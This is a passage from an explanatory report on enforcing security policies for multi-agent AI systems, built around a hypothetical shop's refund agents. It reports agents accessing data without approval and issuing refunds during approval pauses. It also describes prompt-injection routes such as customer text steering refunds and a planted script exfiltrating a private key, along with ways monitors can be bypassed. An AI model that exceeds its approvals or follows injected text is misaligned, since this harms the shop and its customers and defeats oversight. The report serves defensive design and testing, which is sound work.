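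```
Tainted(e) :- CustomerText(e).
Tainted(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Tainted(d).
Deny(a)    :- Refund(a), Tainted(a), not AmountFromWarehouse(a).
```

The first line applies the label "tainted" to anything a customer wrote. The second applies it to anything that depends on a tainted event. The front agent's request depends on the order note, and the payments agent's refund call depends on that request, so both are tainted. The second line refers to itself, so it works for a chain of any length.

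The last line denies a tainted refund unless the amount matches one in the warehouse's report on that order. Without this exception, the rule would block every refund in the shop, because they all begin with a customer's message.

When an agent attempts a call with a side effect, FORGE decides as follows:

1. It holds the call and finds the message that led to it.
2. It waits until the policy engine's copy of the graph includes everything the call depends on.
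3. It gathers facts about the call, the caller's verified identity and the graph.
4. The engine works out everything that follows from those facts and the rules.
5. If the results include a denial, FORGE blocks the call and tells the agent why. If they include a permission and no denial, FORGE releases the call. If they include neither, FORGE applies a default that the operator has chosen.

The operator could choose to allow calls by default, so the shop must set FORGE to deny them.

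Palumbo and colleagues guarantee that no call the policy denies will run if every relevant call reaches the monitor and the facts are accurate. FORGE collects its facts through code added to the agent framework and to common web libraries, so it has the weaknesses of a framework hook. The shop's network controls would block a raw connection that bypassed FORGE, but they couldn't restore an arrow that a compromised agent program had left out of the graph.

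### Labels that cross between agents

Labels work only if each agent passes them on to the next. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) studies CaMeL, a design that keeps untrusted data away from the model that plans an agent's actions. The paper finds that protecting each agent separately doesn't protect the whole system. One agent may treat text as untrusted but then include it in an instruction to another agent, which trusts any instruction from its caller.

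Their repair sends instructions and untrusted data through separate channels. In tests on a multi-agent version of the AgentDojo benchmark, attacks succeeded 12.9% of the time without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL protecting each agent separately and 0.0% with the repair. The last improvement is small, but the repair closes a design gap that other attacks might have exposed more often. In the shop, the front agent should send the payments agent an order number and an amount in fixed fields, with the customer's words in a separate field marked as untrusted.

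Shared files need labels too, and *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) provides them. Tether runs each command in a disposable copy of the file system, works out from the system calls what the command read, copied or sent, and keeps the changes only if the policy allows them. When a command copies a sensitive file, Tether treats the copy as sensitive too. It can therefore allow an agent to upload a report but block the same command later if confidential data has since entered the report. If the nightly refund file had such labels, a line from a customer's note would still be marked as tainted when the payments agent read it hours later.

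On two coding benchmarks, Tether blocked every attack within its scope and wrongly stopped 2.3% and 5.0% of harmless runs. The scope excludes attacks that break no rule about the flow of data, as well as exchanges with databases and background services, which Tether can block but can't follow in detail. A shop that keeps its orders in a database would therefore need another way to label them.

### What FORGE achieved in tests

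Palumbo and colleagues tested FORGE on MALADE, a system of five specialized agents that assesses whether a class of drugs affects a health outcome. The agent that retrieves drug labels from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) needed a supervisor's approval in its current session and had to be working for a user with the right role. They ran three questions five times each under each setup. In the 15 runs that relied on prompts, agents accessed the data 40 times without approval. In the 15 runs with FORGE, they made no unauthorized accesses.

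All 30 runs reached the correct answer. FORGE blocked 40 attempts, after which the agents obtained approval and tried again, and the average run took 67.3 seconds instead of 59.4. The approval was something of a formality, though, because FORGE's message included instructions to keep asking until the agent succeeded. The test shows that FORGE applied the rule every time and that agents could recover from a denial, but not how they would have coped with a supervisor who refused.

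The team also used AgentDojo, with GPT-4o as the agent, to compare two sets of rules. The stricter set, from an earlier system, FIDES, uses information-flow control. It blocks every consequential action once the agent has read untrusted content, and limits where confidential data may go. FORGE's own provenance rules check whether the user asked for that kind of action and whether its target comes from the user or a trusted record. For example, if a user asks the agent to delete the largest file, FORGE itself finds the largest file in the listing and allows the agent to delete only that one.

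Each configuration went through 97 ordinary tasks and 949 attacked runs five times. All three configurations below repeated the user's request to the model after each batch of tool results.

| Configuration | Attacks that succeeded | Ordinary tasks completed | Tasks completed under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated request only | 14.1% | 83.7% | 72.5% |
| With FORGE's provenance rules | 0.9% | 62.5% | 63.8% |
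| With information-flow control | 0.6% | 33.2% | 34.4% |

The provenance rules were nearly as secure as information-flow control and let the agent complete almost twice as many ordinary tasks. The agent still completed about a quarter fewer tasks than it did with prompting alone, which is a large loss for a general-purpose assistant.

The benchmark also counted some attacks as successful even though FORGE had blocked every harmful call. Excluding those attacks, the attack success rate under the provenance rules falls to 0.2%. All the remaining successes were recommendations in the agent's final text, which FORGE did not check.

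Rules written for one business can be enforced without lowering average task success. On τ²-Bench, the researchers wrote several dozen rules each for an airline and a retailer and tested them with Claude Opus 4.5, GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. The agents had the written policy in their prompts both with and without FORGE. With FORGE, average task success rose from 74.7% to 81.5% for the airline and from 86.3% to 87.4% for the retailer.

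Not every model benefited, and Gemini did slightly worse in both domains. But denials often seem to have helped agents correct their mistakes. FORGE blocked at least one call in 131 of the 1,368 retail runs, and 108 of those runs still succeeded. The blocked calls included 24 refunds to the wrong destination. The shop's work is closer to this retailer's than to AgentDojo's varied tasks, so the shop can reasonably hope for rules that stop bad refunds without stopping many good ones.

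Speed is unlikely to be a problem. With 32 agents running at once, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. Most of the extra time in the tests came from agents retrying after a denial.

### A privacy case with four agents

Palumbo and colleagues also applied FORGE to OpenClaw, a personal assistant that serves several people through different messaging channels. All the conversations share one memory, so a health problem that the owner mentions in private could surface when a manager asks about scheduling. The researchers split the assistant into four agents, one each for the owner, the manager, the project team and outside clients, and gave each agent its own files. Their rules allow questions along four of the 12 possible routes between agents. FORGE checks each question before it reaches the other agent and each answer before it goes back.

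In one scenario, the manager's agent asks whether the owner, Alex, is free for a meeting. The owner's agent drafts an answer that mentions medical appointments and a dinner with Alex's parents. A rule prohibits giving reasons for being unavailable, and a language model checks the draft for them. FORGE blocks the draft. On the second attempt, the model that wrote the draft receives only that draft and an explanation of the problem, without the private conversations, so it can remove details but can't look up new ones. The manager learns only which times are free.

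In the other scenario, a client asks the project agent about an unreleased product. The rule requires the event graph to contain a vice president's approval that the answer depends on. Without one, FORGE blocks the answer, however the agent phrases it.

The approval rule gives the same result every time. The rule on reasons depends on a language model, which becomes part of the trusted computing base and can miss a carefully worded reference to a doctor. Palumbo and colleagues present these scenarios as demonstrations and don't measure how often the model fails. The shop should use a model inside a rule only where it can tolerate some misses, and probably never for refunds.

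### Choosing a policy language

Some of FORGE's rules could not be moved to Cedar, because Cedar evaluates each request without regard to what happened earlier. That restriction makes Cedar's rules easier to analyze automatically. Dogwood's rules can depend on earlier events, but according to InfoQ, Cedar's analysis tools can't handle a set of rules that uses these history conditions. AWS gives this as the reason for making Dogwood a separate language.

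Open Policy Agent uses a language called Rego. According to its *Policy Language*, Rego was inspired by Datalog and extends it to structured documents such as JSON, the format most web services use for data. An organization that already checks web requests with Rego could write rules for agents in the same language.

| Language | What its rules can use | Which of the shop's rules it suits | Main drawback |
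|---|---|---|---|
| Cedar | The current request and stored facts about the parties | Per-call rule | No history of its own |
| Dogwood | The same, plus earlier events in the session | Order rule | Loses Cedar's automated analysis |
| Rego | Structured data that the application supplies | Per-call rule; order rule if the data includes the history | The shop must record the history |
| Datalog, in FORGE | The current request and the event graph | All three | No built-in notion of time |

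Dogwood can express some influence rules, but Sistla and colleagues point out that systems based on event history have to spell out a fixed number of steps. A rule written for two agents would miss an influence that passed through three. Datalog doesn't have this limit because its rules can refer to themselves, and evaluation always finishes with a single answer. However, a limit such as "three refunds an hour" takes extra work in Datalog, because the rule's author has to handle the timestamps.

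The shop could start with the per-call rule in Cedar, which would stop the largest losses, and add the order rule in Dogwood later without rewriting anything, since every valid Cedar rule is also valid in Dogwood. The influence rule is worth the extra machinery only where the shop's database can't supply the right value. If the warehouse recorded its refund amounts in the database, a per-call rule could compare the request with the record.

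### Translating a written policy

Most organizations already have their rules in ordinary prose, and a language model can draft the formal version. *Executable Governance for AI* (2025) warns that ambiguous text can produce incomplete or incorrect rules. For example, the shop's rule "Refunds above EUR 200 need a person's approval" doesn't specify whether two refunds of EUR 150 on the same order need approval. A model will choose one reading and may not mention the other.

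One way to limit the model's mistakes is to give it less to write. In *Extracting Next Generation Access Control Policies from Natural Language Using LLMs* (2026), the model only fills in a fixed template, and a conventional program turns the template into the policy. This guarantees that the rules are correctly formatted, but they can still have the wrong meaning.

Automated tools can find some errors in what a rule means. AWS's service drafts Cedar rules from plain English, then looks for rules that are too permissive or too restrictive, or whose conditions can never hold. AWS rejects a rule in strict mode if these checks find a problem, but in the other mode it checks only that the rule fits the schema, the list of names and data types that rules may use.

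Such tools can't tell whether a reasonable rule matches the sentence it came from. AWS's refund example limits refunds to "$500 or less", but its Cedar rule permits only amounts below 500, which excludes a refund of exactly $500. The rule is valid and sensible, so only someone who compared it with the sentence would find the mistake.

Palumbo and colleagues make that comparison in two ways. To check coverage, they split the written policy into numbered requirements and link each rule to the requirement it implements, which makes it easy to spot a requirement without a rule or a rule without a requirement. To check faithfulness, they ask a model to describe a rule in plain language without seeing the original sentence, then compare the description with that sentence. Hiding the sentence keeps the model from reading the intended meaning into a faulty rule.

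They also compared the rules' decisions with a language model's judgments on recorded calls, and revised the rules until the only disagreements left were ones they had traced to the model's mistakes. They translated the airline policy this way five times and tried each version on three new tasks, five times per task. Two versions matched the handwritten policy's perfect score. The worst completed 10 of its 15 runs, failing one task all five times.

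Seven of the eight failures across all five versions came from that same task, in which the rules blocked a legitimate cancellation. The main fault was that the translated rules required every customer to give an approved reason for canceling, while the written policy required one only from customers relying on travel insurance. The recordings had not revealed the mistake because they contained only three attempted cancellations, all of which broke the policy. A rule that blocked every cancellation would have matched the judge's decisions on all three.

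The translator and the judge were also the same model, so a sentence it consistently misread would have produced no disagreement. A person should therefore choose the test cases for the shop's refund rules and decide the right answer to each. The cases should include refunds that the shop wants to allow, amounts of EUR 199.99, EUR 200 and EUR 200.01, and the pair of EUR 150 refunds. The shop's managers will have to decide the right answer for that pair before anyone can test for it.

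## Making sure that what was checked is what happens

The shop's gateway checks a request against its rules, but money moves only when the payment provider acts on that request. The provider may interpret the request differently from the gateway, or circumstances may change while the gateway or a manager is still deciding.

### Two readings of one request

Istio documents a simple case of the first gap. An operator writes a rule that rejects requests for the path /data/secret, and a request arrives for /data//secret, with an extra slash. The proxy compares the two paths, finds that they differ and lets the request through. Both programs work as designed, but the application behind the proxy treats a double slash as a single one, so it returns the secret page.

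One fix is normalization, which rewrites every path into a standard form before the proxy applies its rules. Istio offers four settings, one of which leaves paths unchanged. The default resolves parts such as ".." and converts backslashes, but it doesn't merge repeated slashes, so it wouldn't catch the example above. A stricter setting merges them, and the strictest also decodes slashes written as percent codes. The proxy then forwards the normalized path it checked. This matters as much as the rewriting, because an application that received the original path could still interpret it differently.

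Istio advises operators to choose the strictest setting if they are unsure, because it is practically impossible to know what every layer of a complicated system does to a path. It also recommends testing both requests that should pass and requests that should fail.

The other fix is to block any request that the rules don't explicitly allow. If a rule permits only /public, an oddly written path doesn't match it, and the worst result is an unexpected error.

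Listing what is allowed doesn't help with amounts. Suppose the front agent writes "1.500" in the amount field. A program using English number formats reads this as one and a half euros, while one using German formats reads it as fifteen hundred. If the gateway uses the English reading, the refund is far below EUR 200 and a permit for small refunds matches, but the provider could still pay out EUR 1,500. The shop needs a canonical form, a single agreed way to write each value. Its Cedar rules already use whole numbers of cents, so the gateway should reject anything else instead of guessing. It should also write the provider's request itself, using the number it checked, and never forward the agent's text.

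### Approving one exact call

A manager's approval can be ambiguous too. If it covers "the refund on the kettle order" without fixing the amount, it could release EUR 350 or EUR 3,500. Binding the approval to the call's exact arguments prevents this, usually by putting the call into canonical form and approving a hash of that form.

*Faramesh* (2026) gives an example of three requests to send the same email. They differ in field order, a trailing space in the message and an empty extra field, but all three reduce to the same canonical form and so have the same hash. Choosing which differences to ignore takes some judgment, because a trailing space is harmless in an email but might matter in a file name. The gate must therefore send the call without anything it discarded before the check.

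Two programs can also produce different canonical forms of the same data. *ZeroGate* (2026) sorts field names, keeps lists in order and rejects numbers it can't represent, but it cautions that these conventions are not a proven standard across programming languages. If the shop wrote its gateway in one language and its approval service in another, the two might compute different hashes for the same refund. The gateway would then block a valid refund, which is inconvenient but safe.

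A simpler design never asks the agent for the arguments a second time. The system in *Agent-First Tool API* (2026) saves the complete call when it requests approval, and resumes from the saved copy once the approval arrives. Many products don't tie an approval to the exact call. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) could measure this for eight approval mechanisms, of which three did so, one did so partly and four did not.

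An approval should also work only once. In *Agenra* (2026), each permit covers one operation with its exact arguments, and the first attempt uses it up even if the tool fails. If a EUR 350 refund failed, the shop's manager would have to approve it again. This is inconvenient, but the tool may have paid the refund before reporting the failure, so an automatic retry could pay the customer twice.

### Garfinkel's five kinds of fault

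Builders of operating system monitors ran into both gaps long before AI agents existed. In *Traps and Pitfalls*, Garfinkel (2003) describes the mistakes his team made with Janus, a tool that confined a program by intercepting its system calls. A module in the kernel held each sensitive call while a separate program checked it against a policy, so Janus had both an enforcement point and a policy engine. He sorted the mistakes into five kinds, which the table lists with a similar fault in the shop for each.

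| Kind of fault | Example from Janus | Similar fault in the shop | Repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the system's state or logic incorrectly | Janus kept its own record of each connection's type, and the record could become wrong | The gateway keeps its own list of refunds and misses those that staff issue by hand | Ask the system that holds the real record |
| Overlooking indirect paths | A program that couldn't open any files could still create one by crashing | An agent marks an order as overpaid, and the accounting software returns the difference | List every way to cause the effect, and check each one |
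| Race conditions | The file behind an approved name could change before the kernel opened it | An agent changes the amount after the manager approves it | Act on a copy that the caller can't change |
| Restricting a complex interface incorrectly | Successive limits on symbolic links, which are names that point to other files, each left a gap | A rule blocks refunds but allows order cancellations, which trigger refunds | Allow only a pattern of use that is easy to verify |
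| Side effects of denial | Some programs keep running with high privileges if a monitor blocks their attempt to give them up | A block on all calls to the provider also stops the call that cancels a mistaken refund | Let through calls that reduce authority or harm |

The fault in the first row went unnoticed for several years, although experienced Unix programmers wrote the code and others reviewed it. The team found it only during a rewrite and fixed it by querying the kernel directly. They also replaced their own code for working out canonical file names with a call to the kernel's function, which removed several hundred lines from the policy engine.

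Converting a file name to canonical form doesn't prevent race conditions. Garfinkel explains that a monitor could follow a symbolic link to the real file and approve that file's name, but another process could then replace the file with a new link before the kernel opened it, so the approved name would refer to something else.

Janus protected a call's arguments by copying them into kernel memory. The policy engine checked that copy, and the kernel then used it. Garfinkel considered a proxy that would open files on the program's behalf, which would prevent both kinds of race. The shop's gateway can work like that proxy because it holds the provider's key and sends each refund itself.

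Janus did not support multithreaded programs, largely because one thread could change something while Janus was checking another thread's call. Any system of several agents has the same problem.

### Approvals that go out of date

A saved copy keeps the request from changing, but the facts that made the request acceptable can still change. In an example from *Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), an application approves payment of an invoice just before the vendor goes on a blocklist, after which nobody would approve the same call.

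Better prompts and monitoring only partly solve this problem. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), a survey, reports on a benchmark of 66 tasks for such faults. Combining rewritten prompts, monitoring for changes, and tools that check and act in one operation reduced the share of faulty runs from 12% to 8%.

Zhang and colleagues built EffectMatch, which ties each approval to a single use and to the current version of the task's data, so the approval becomes invalid if the data changes. A program must claim the approval before it acts. If it crashes after that, the approval stays spent, and the program can't reuse it after restarting.

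EffectMatch also compares the result with what the application approved. If the database supports it, the system makes the change inside a transaction, which the database can still undo, and lists everything that changed. In one example, marking an invoice as paid also triggered a notification that nobody had approved, so EffectMatch undid both. On 12 business tasks, it let every correct run through and rejected the wrong result in all 39 combinations of task and fault.

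A refund through an outside company can't be undone this way. If the provider's reply gets lost, EffectMatch can only record the outcome as unknown and stop the work that depends on it. The shop can still use the idea of checking current data. When a manager approves a refund, the gateway should apply all its rules again to the latest records before sending the refund.

### Four promises a stop should keep

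The longest gap between a request and its effect is usually the wait for a person. In July 2026, Khan set out what an operator can reasonably expect when a run pauses or stops. His definition amounts to four promises:

1. While a run waits for approval, none of its actions that need approval takes effect.
2. A rejected action never takes effect.
3. When a run resumes, no action happens twice.
4. Once the caller learns that a run has ended through cancellation or a timeout, nothing more from that run takes effect.

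An action takes effect when the tool can no longer take it back, such as when the tool submits a refund that the provider will pay. The promises don't guarantee that anyone will decide on a request, so a request can wait forever without breaking them.

The frameworks' makers have not formally made these promises. Khan infers them from the features' names and documentation. For example, LangGraph's documentation says that developers can "pause graph execution at specific points and wait for external input", which most readers would take to mean that the whole run pauses.

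The timeline below compares the framework's pause alone with a separate gate, using the earlier case in which the payments agent's model requests approval and issues the refund in the same response.

| Time | Framework's pause alone | Separate gate |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00:00 | The model returns two calls: ask a manager to approve a EUR 350 refund, and issue the refund | The same |
| 14:00:01 | The approval branch pauses, but the refund branch continues and the provider pays EUR 350 | The approval branch pauses, and the gate holds the refund |
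| 14:00:02 | The manager's screen shows "waiting for approval" | The same |
| 14:07:00 | The manager clicks "reject" | The manager clicks "reject", and the gate discards the refund |
| 14:07:01 | The agent tells the customer that the shop has refused a refund it has already paid | The agent tells the customer that the shop has refused the refund, and no money has moved |

A faster manager couldn't have prevented the payment, because in Khan's tests the second action finished within the same step that raised the pause, before anyone could respond. The action ran every time, whether the pause lasted zero seconds or two. In a demonstration with a real web request, the request arrived 512 ms before the rejection.

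The shop's EUR 200 rule would also have stopped this refund. But after a denial, the payments agent has to try again once the manager approves, and it may send different details. With a hold, the gateway can keep the original request until the manager decides.

### How six frameworks performed

The table shows which failures Khan's scripted workflows revealed.

| Framework | Action runs during an approval pause | Action repeats on resume | Action lands after cancellation | Action lands after a timeout |
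|---|---|---|---|---|
| LangGraph (Python) | Yes | Yes | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| LangGraph.js | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Yes | No | Yes, on a worker thread | No |
| CrewAI | Has no approval before actions | Not tested | Yes, on a worker thread | Yes, but the caller hears of the timeout only afterwards |

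A worker thread runs a tool separately from the main program, which often can't interrupt it. A developer might therefore lose the fourth promise just by changing how a tool runs.

The differences between frameworks show that most of these failures are avoidable. LangGraph restarts the interrupted step from its beginning, so an action placed before the approval request happens twice. The three frameworks with no repeated actions save completed work. OpenAI's SDK doesn't allow a timeout on a tool it can't cancel, which is less convenient but avoids implying that the timeout would stop the tool.

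Khan generated 1,000 random LangGraph workflows, each with one approval request, to test whether the leaks during approval pauses occurred only in his hand-written examples. All 577 actions that LangGraph scheduled in the same step as the request ran during the pause. None of the 331 parallel actions in later steps did, nor did any of the 363 actions that followed the request on its own branch.

A developer who controls the order of steps can therefore prevent the leak by putting the approval first. This is harder when a model chooses the calls as it works.

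### How often models trigger the leak

The 215 leaks in 1,200 live runs came from three tasks that Khan chose because they tended to produce parallel calls. GPT-4o leaked in 133 of its 300 runs, Llama 3.3 70B in 56 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 26, while DeepSeek's model never did. GPT-4o leaked at similar rates on two other frameworks, in 121 of 300 runs on LlamaIndex Workflows and 143 of 300 on LangGraph.js. These models are older than the ones most companies would choose now, so the rates are a poor guide to how often a new system would leak.

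Unsurprisingly, every parallel plan leaked, because the test program always put the approval request on one branch and the action on another. The models affected only how often this arrangement occurred.

This rarely arose on tasks that Khan had not written himself. He ran GPT-4o and Claude on the airline and retail tasks in τ-bench, where they made tool calls in 431 turns. In 71 of those turns, the model called for a consequential action, but never alongside a harmless lookup. The models usually gathered information in parallel and then acted one step at a time. GPT-4o called for several consequential actions at once in nine of the 52 turns where it called for any, and Claude never did.

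Tasks that need two separate actions had the opposite result. When Khan gave GPT-4o jobs such as deploying software and notifying the team, the model issued both actions at once in all 500 runs. He picked these jobs because they called for two actions, but such work isn't unusual. In τ-bench, the reference solutions for 45 of the 115 retail tasks and 15 of the 50 airline tasks include at least two consequential actions.

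The shop's risk therefore depends on what it asks its agents to do. If the payments agent only issues refunds, the leak may never occur. If the shop also asks that agent to email a confirmation, the model may make several calls together.

### Serialize, leak or use a separate gate

Khan argues that a framework has three options when an approval request and another consequential action share a step. It can hold the action until the decision is made, so the two no longer run in parallel. It can let the action go ahead without waiting for the decision. Or it can require permission for the action from a component outside the step's schedule.

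The argument assumes that branches of one step can run at the same time and complete their actions independently. It also assumes that an approval request pauses only its own branch, and that no decision can arrive until the step returns control to its caller. Another branch can then reach its action while the approval is still pending. If nothing delays that action, it leaks, taking effect before the decision. If the step's schedule delays it, the framework has serialized the branches. Anything else that delays it counts as a separate gate.

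The argument is hard to fault because its last option covers every remaining case, but it depends mostly on its two assumptions. Both describe design choices that a framework can change. The agent supplied with τ-bench, for example, keeps only the first call from each turn, so it has no parallel branches. A framework could also inspect all the calls in a response before starting any, and pause the whole group if one needs approval.

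Either change is a form of serialization, and it may add little delay. Lookups can still run in parallel if the framework delays only actions with side effects. A refund takes about a second and an approval takes minutes, so the shop would lose almost no time.

Khan accepts that a framework could include its own suitable gate. He prefers an external one because it works with several frameworks and doesn't depend on each maker fixing the problem and keeping it fixed. An external gate can also prevent repeated actions and actions that arrive after a cancellation, which serialization doesn't address. For the shop, these practical reasons are stronger than the three-way argument, which covers only the approval pause.

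### The gate's rules

SoundGate, Khan's external gate, identifies an action by its run and by a key that should stay the same if the framework repeats the action. Before a tool acts, its wrapper submits both to the gate, along with a flag that shows whether the action needs approval. The gate then applies these rules in order:

1. Fence: if someone has canceled the run, refuse the action.
2. Deduplicate: if the gate has already released this action in this run, refuse it.
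3. Reject: if someone has already rejected this action, refuse it.
4. Hold: if the action needs approval, keep it until a decision arrives.
5. Otherwise, release it.

Canceling a run also discards its held actions. If one manager cancels the refund run at 14:05 and another approves the refund at 14:07, the refund is not issued. A hold stops only the action itself, so the agents can continue with lookups and other work.

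Each decision carries a code made with a secret key, so an agent without the key can't approve its own request. Because a hold could last forever, Khan also tested a small program that rejects any request left undecided past a deadline. The gate then refused a valid approval that arrived after the deadline.

The shop could use a key that names both the order and the returned item. If every attempt gets a new key, the gate won't detect a repeated refund and will pay it twice. If the key is just the order number, the gate will block a legitimate second refund for another item on that order. The gate also tracks each run separately, so two runs could still refund the same item. To prevent this, the gateway needs to check the total already refunded in the shop's own database.

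SoundGate's rules don't cover a call's arguments unless the key includes them. With a key such as "kettle refund, order 1042", a manager could approve a refund of EUR 350 and the tool could then send EUR 3,500. The gateway should store the exact call with its key and send only that call. It should also set the approval flag itself, based on the amount, instead of accepting the flag from the agent.

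Refusing duplicates means an action happens at most once, but it may not happen at all. If the tool crashes after the gate releases a refund but before the provider receives it, the gate will refuse the next attempt and the customer won't be paid. The gateway should check with the provider whether the refund exists before a person authorizes another try.

The gate needs to make a separate decision on each stage of a two-stage payment. A provider may first reserve money on a card and then collect it, and rejecting the collection doesn't release the reservation.

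Agents can also act on old information during a hold. While the EUR 350 refund is on hold, the front agent might look up the order, find no refund and offer the customer a replacement. *Agent-First Tool API* lets an agent do other work while an approval is pending, which saves time but makes this mistake more likely. The gateway can reduce the risk by marking the order "refund pending" as soon as it holds the request.

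### The comparison with Temporal

A team might move its agents to Temporal, a system for running long workflows that must survive crashes, to avoid these problems. Temporal records the result of each completed activity, its term for a unit of work such as a refund. After a restart, it reads the recorded result instead of running the activity again. Khan tested Temporal against the same four promises, with automatic retries turned off so they couldn't affect the results.

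Temporal resumed workflows as promised. An action completed before an approval request ran only once, even when the system was forced to rebuild the whole workflow from its records. But a parallel action still ran while the workflow waited for approval, and a later rejection couldn't undo it. Temporal's documentation doesn't suggest that waiting in one branch pauses the others, so this is expected behavior, but it is still a problem for a manager who clicks "reject".

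Cancellation worked only for activities that regularly reported back to Temporal, because that is how they learn of a cancellation. An activity that didn't report back completed its action after the caller had seen the cancellation. Actions could also take effect after a timeout.

Moving to Temporal would therefore stop actions from repeating on resume, but the shop would still need a gate for its approvals. Khan added SoundGate to the Temporal activities with a wrapper of about 20 lines. SoundGate held the parallel action during the pause and blocked it after the rejection.

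## What a policy engine cannot enforce

Even if the shop has closed every route around its gateway, and the gateway sends exactly the call it checked, there are still rules it cannot enforce. The gateway decides on one call at a time, based on what has happened so far. The evidence of a violation may appear later, in a different run, or not in any call.

### What watching and halting can achieve

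*Enforceable Security Policies* (Schneider, 2000) studies monitors that watch a program's steps and halt the program when its next step would break a policy. Reference monitors and firewalls work this way. Such a monitor has no information about what the program will do later or what it would have done with different data. Schneider proved that these monitors can enforce only safety properties.

A safety property is a rule that some bad thing never happens. More exactly, if a run σ breaks the rule, there is a step i such that every run beginning with the first i steps of σ also breaks it. Here is how three rules for the shop compare with that definition.

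| Rule | What a violation looks like | Can a monitor that only watches and halts enforce it? |
|---|---|---|
| Approval rule: no refund above EUR 200 before a manager approves it | A EUR 350 refund with no approval before it | Yes |
| Answer rule: every customer eventually gets an answer | No finite run shows one, because the answer could still come | No |
| Privacy rule: replies reveal nothing about other customers | Two runs whose replies differ only because another customer's data differs | No |

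For the approval rule, the monitor can be a machine with two states for each large refund, "not approved" and "approved". A manager's approval moves it from the first to the second. If the agent attempts the refund in the "not approved" state, the machine has no permitted move, so the monitor stops the call. FORGE's history-based rules and permitted call graphs are larger versions of the same idea.

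Adding a deadline to the answer rule makes it a safety property, but a policy engine still can't enforce it. "Every customer gets an answer within 24 hours" is a safety property because nothing can repair a violation once the 24 hours have passed. Schneider points out that a monitor can't enforce a limit measured in seconds, because halting a program does not stop the clock. Halting the front agent would only delay the answer. The shop needs something that acts before the deadline, such as a timer that gives the message to a member of staff after 20 hours.

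In Schneider's example from online commerce, once a customer has paid, a monitor can prevent the seller from doing anything except deliver the service. It can't make the seller deliver, because the seller may stop acting altogether. Likewise, the gateway can block a refund that the shop doesn't owe, but it can't make the payments agent issue a refund that the shop does owe.

The privacy rule is unenforceable for a different reason. Whether a reply reveals something depends on what the agent would have replied if the other customer's data had been different, and no single run contains that information. The shop can instead enforce a stricter rule, such as "the front agent never receives another customer's records". This rule is a safety property, but it also prevents harmless uses of the data, such as telling a customer how many other buyers returned the same kettle. Schneider warns of this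 drawback. In the extreme case, a policy that permits nothing satisfies every rule of this kind but is useless.

### Holding an effect until the evidence arrives

A monitor can enforce more policies if it can hold an action and perform it later. *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors* (Ligatti, Bauer and Walker, 2005) models such monitors as edit automata, which can suppress a program's actions and insert others. When the program attempts an action, the monitor reports success without performing it. It collects further actions in the same way until the whole sequence is acceptable, then performs them all. Databases use the same technique for transactions.

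Suppose every refund needs a matching entry in the shop's accounts, which the payments agent writes after paying. A refund without an entry breaks this rule only until the agent writes one, so the rule is not a safety property. A gateway that can only allow or block calls must either release the refund without knowing whether an entry will follow, or block a refund that the agent would have recorded. *What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) proves that checks on agents' tool calls have this limit, using a rule that a confirmation must eventually follow every payment. A gateway that can hold effects can keep the refund until the agent submits the entry, then release both, so a refund without an entry is never paid.

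Ligatti and colleagues call the rules this technique covers "renewal properties". An endless run obeys such a rule exactly when it keeps reaching points where the run so far obeys the rule. Every safety property is a renewal property, and so are many rules about transactions.

A policy engine still cannot enforce the answer rule. New questions arrive before the agents have answered all the old ones, so even a shop that answers every question may always have at least one open. Ligatti and colleagues give an equivalent example, a program that must eventually close every resource it opens. Their monitors can enforce this for one resource but not for two.

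A monitor can also hold an action only if the program can continue without the action's real result. It can't hold an email, for example, if the program needs the reply to continue. If the shop's accounting entry had to include the payment provider's receipt number, the gateway would have to release the refund to get the number, and it would again be unable to enforce the rule.

### Kairos, a monitor that can defer

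Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, apply this idea to agents. Their system, Kairos, runs an unmodified agent in a small virtual machine and places the monitor at its edge. For each effect, the monitor can release, refuse or defer:

1. It refuses anything that an explicit rule forbids.
2. It releases an effect if the values that steer it, such as the recipient, come from a trusted source, and if the destination may receive the data.
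3. It defers everything else. File changes go to a private copy, and requests that send something wait at a proxy while the agent continues with a stand-in result. If the agent needs the real answer to a request, Kairos has to decide on it immediately.
4. Before a held effect becomes irreversible, a person or a language model releases or discards it, taking into account the user's task and what the agent has done since.

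In one example, a coding agent follows an outside setup guide and adds a script that runs whenever the agent saves its work to the project's history. Many legitimate projects use such scripts, so Kairos holds the change and lets the agent continue. When the script runs, it tries to send out a private key, and the policy blocks the request. The judge now has a good reason to discard the script, which a monitor would have lacked if it had to decide as soon as the agent added the script.

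Hempel and colleagues tested Kairos on AgentDojo and two extensions of it: AgentDyn, which has open-ended tasks, and AutoDojo, which has an attacker that adapts to the defense. For the extensions, they took the results without a defense from the benchmarks' own publications.

| Benchmark | Attacks that succeeded, without and with Kairos | Ordinary tasks completed, without and with Kairos |
|---|---|---|
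| AgentDojo | 47.0%, 2.7% | 82.7%, 85.1% |
| AgentDyn | 37.8%, 1.7% | 53.3%, 51.7% |
| AutoDojo | 52.4%, 8.8% | 66.7%, 65.3% |

Hempel and colleagues also ran a strict version on AgentDojo that refused everything Kairos would have deferred. Attack success stayed about the same, but the agent completed only 42.7% of its ordinary tasks. So the fixed rules provided the security, and Kairos recovered the lost work by holding effects and asking a model. The strict version did neither, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the recovery came from holding. They add that none of these benchmarks builds an attack out of individually legitimate steps, which is where holding should help most. The tests also used simulated tools connected through an adapter, not the virtual machine.

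Holding an effect makes a task less likely to succeed when later steps depend on that effect. On AgentDyn's attacked runs, the agent completed 37.1% of its tasks with Kairos, compared with 55.5% without a defense. Tasks that continued past one held effect kept 90% of their success rate, and those that continued past two or more kept 62%.

Kairos can discard a held effect, but it can't erase the agent's memory of performing it, so it has to notify the agent that the effect didn't happen. If the shop's gateway held a refund and let the front agent carry on, it would also have to hold the message telling the customer about the refund. Kairos does this by grouping a held effect with those that follow it and resolving them together.

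### Permitted refunds that add up

Suppose the shop caps every refund at EUR 500, even with a manager's approval. Ten approved refunds of EUR 450 are each within the cap but total EUR 4,500. The managers who approved them may each have seen only one.

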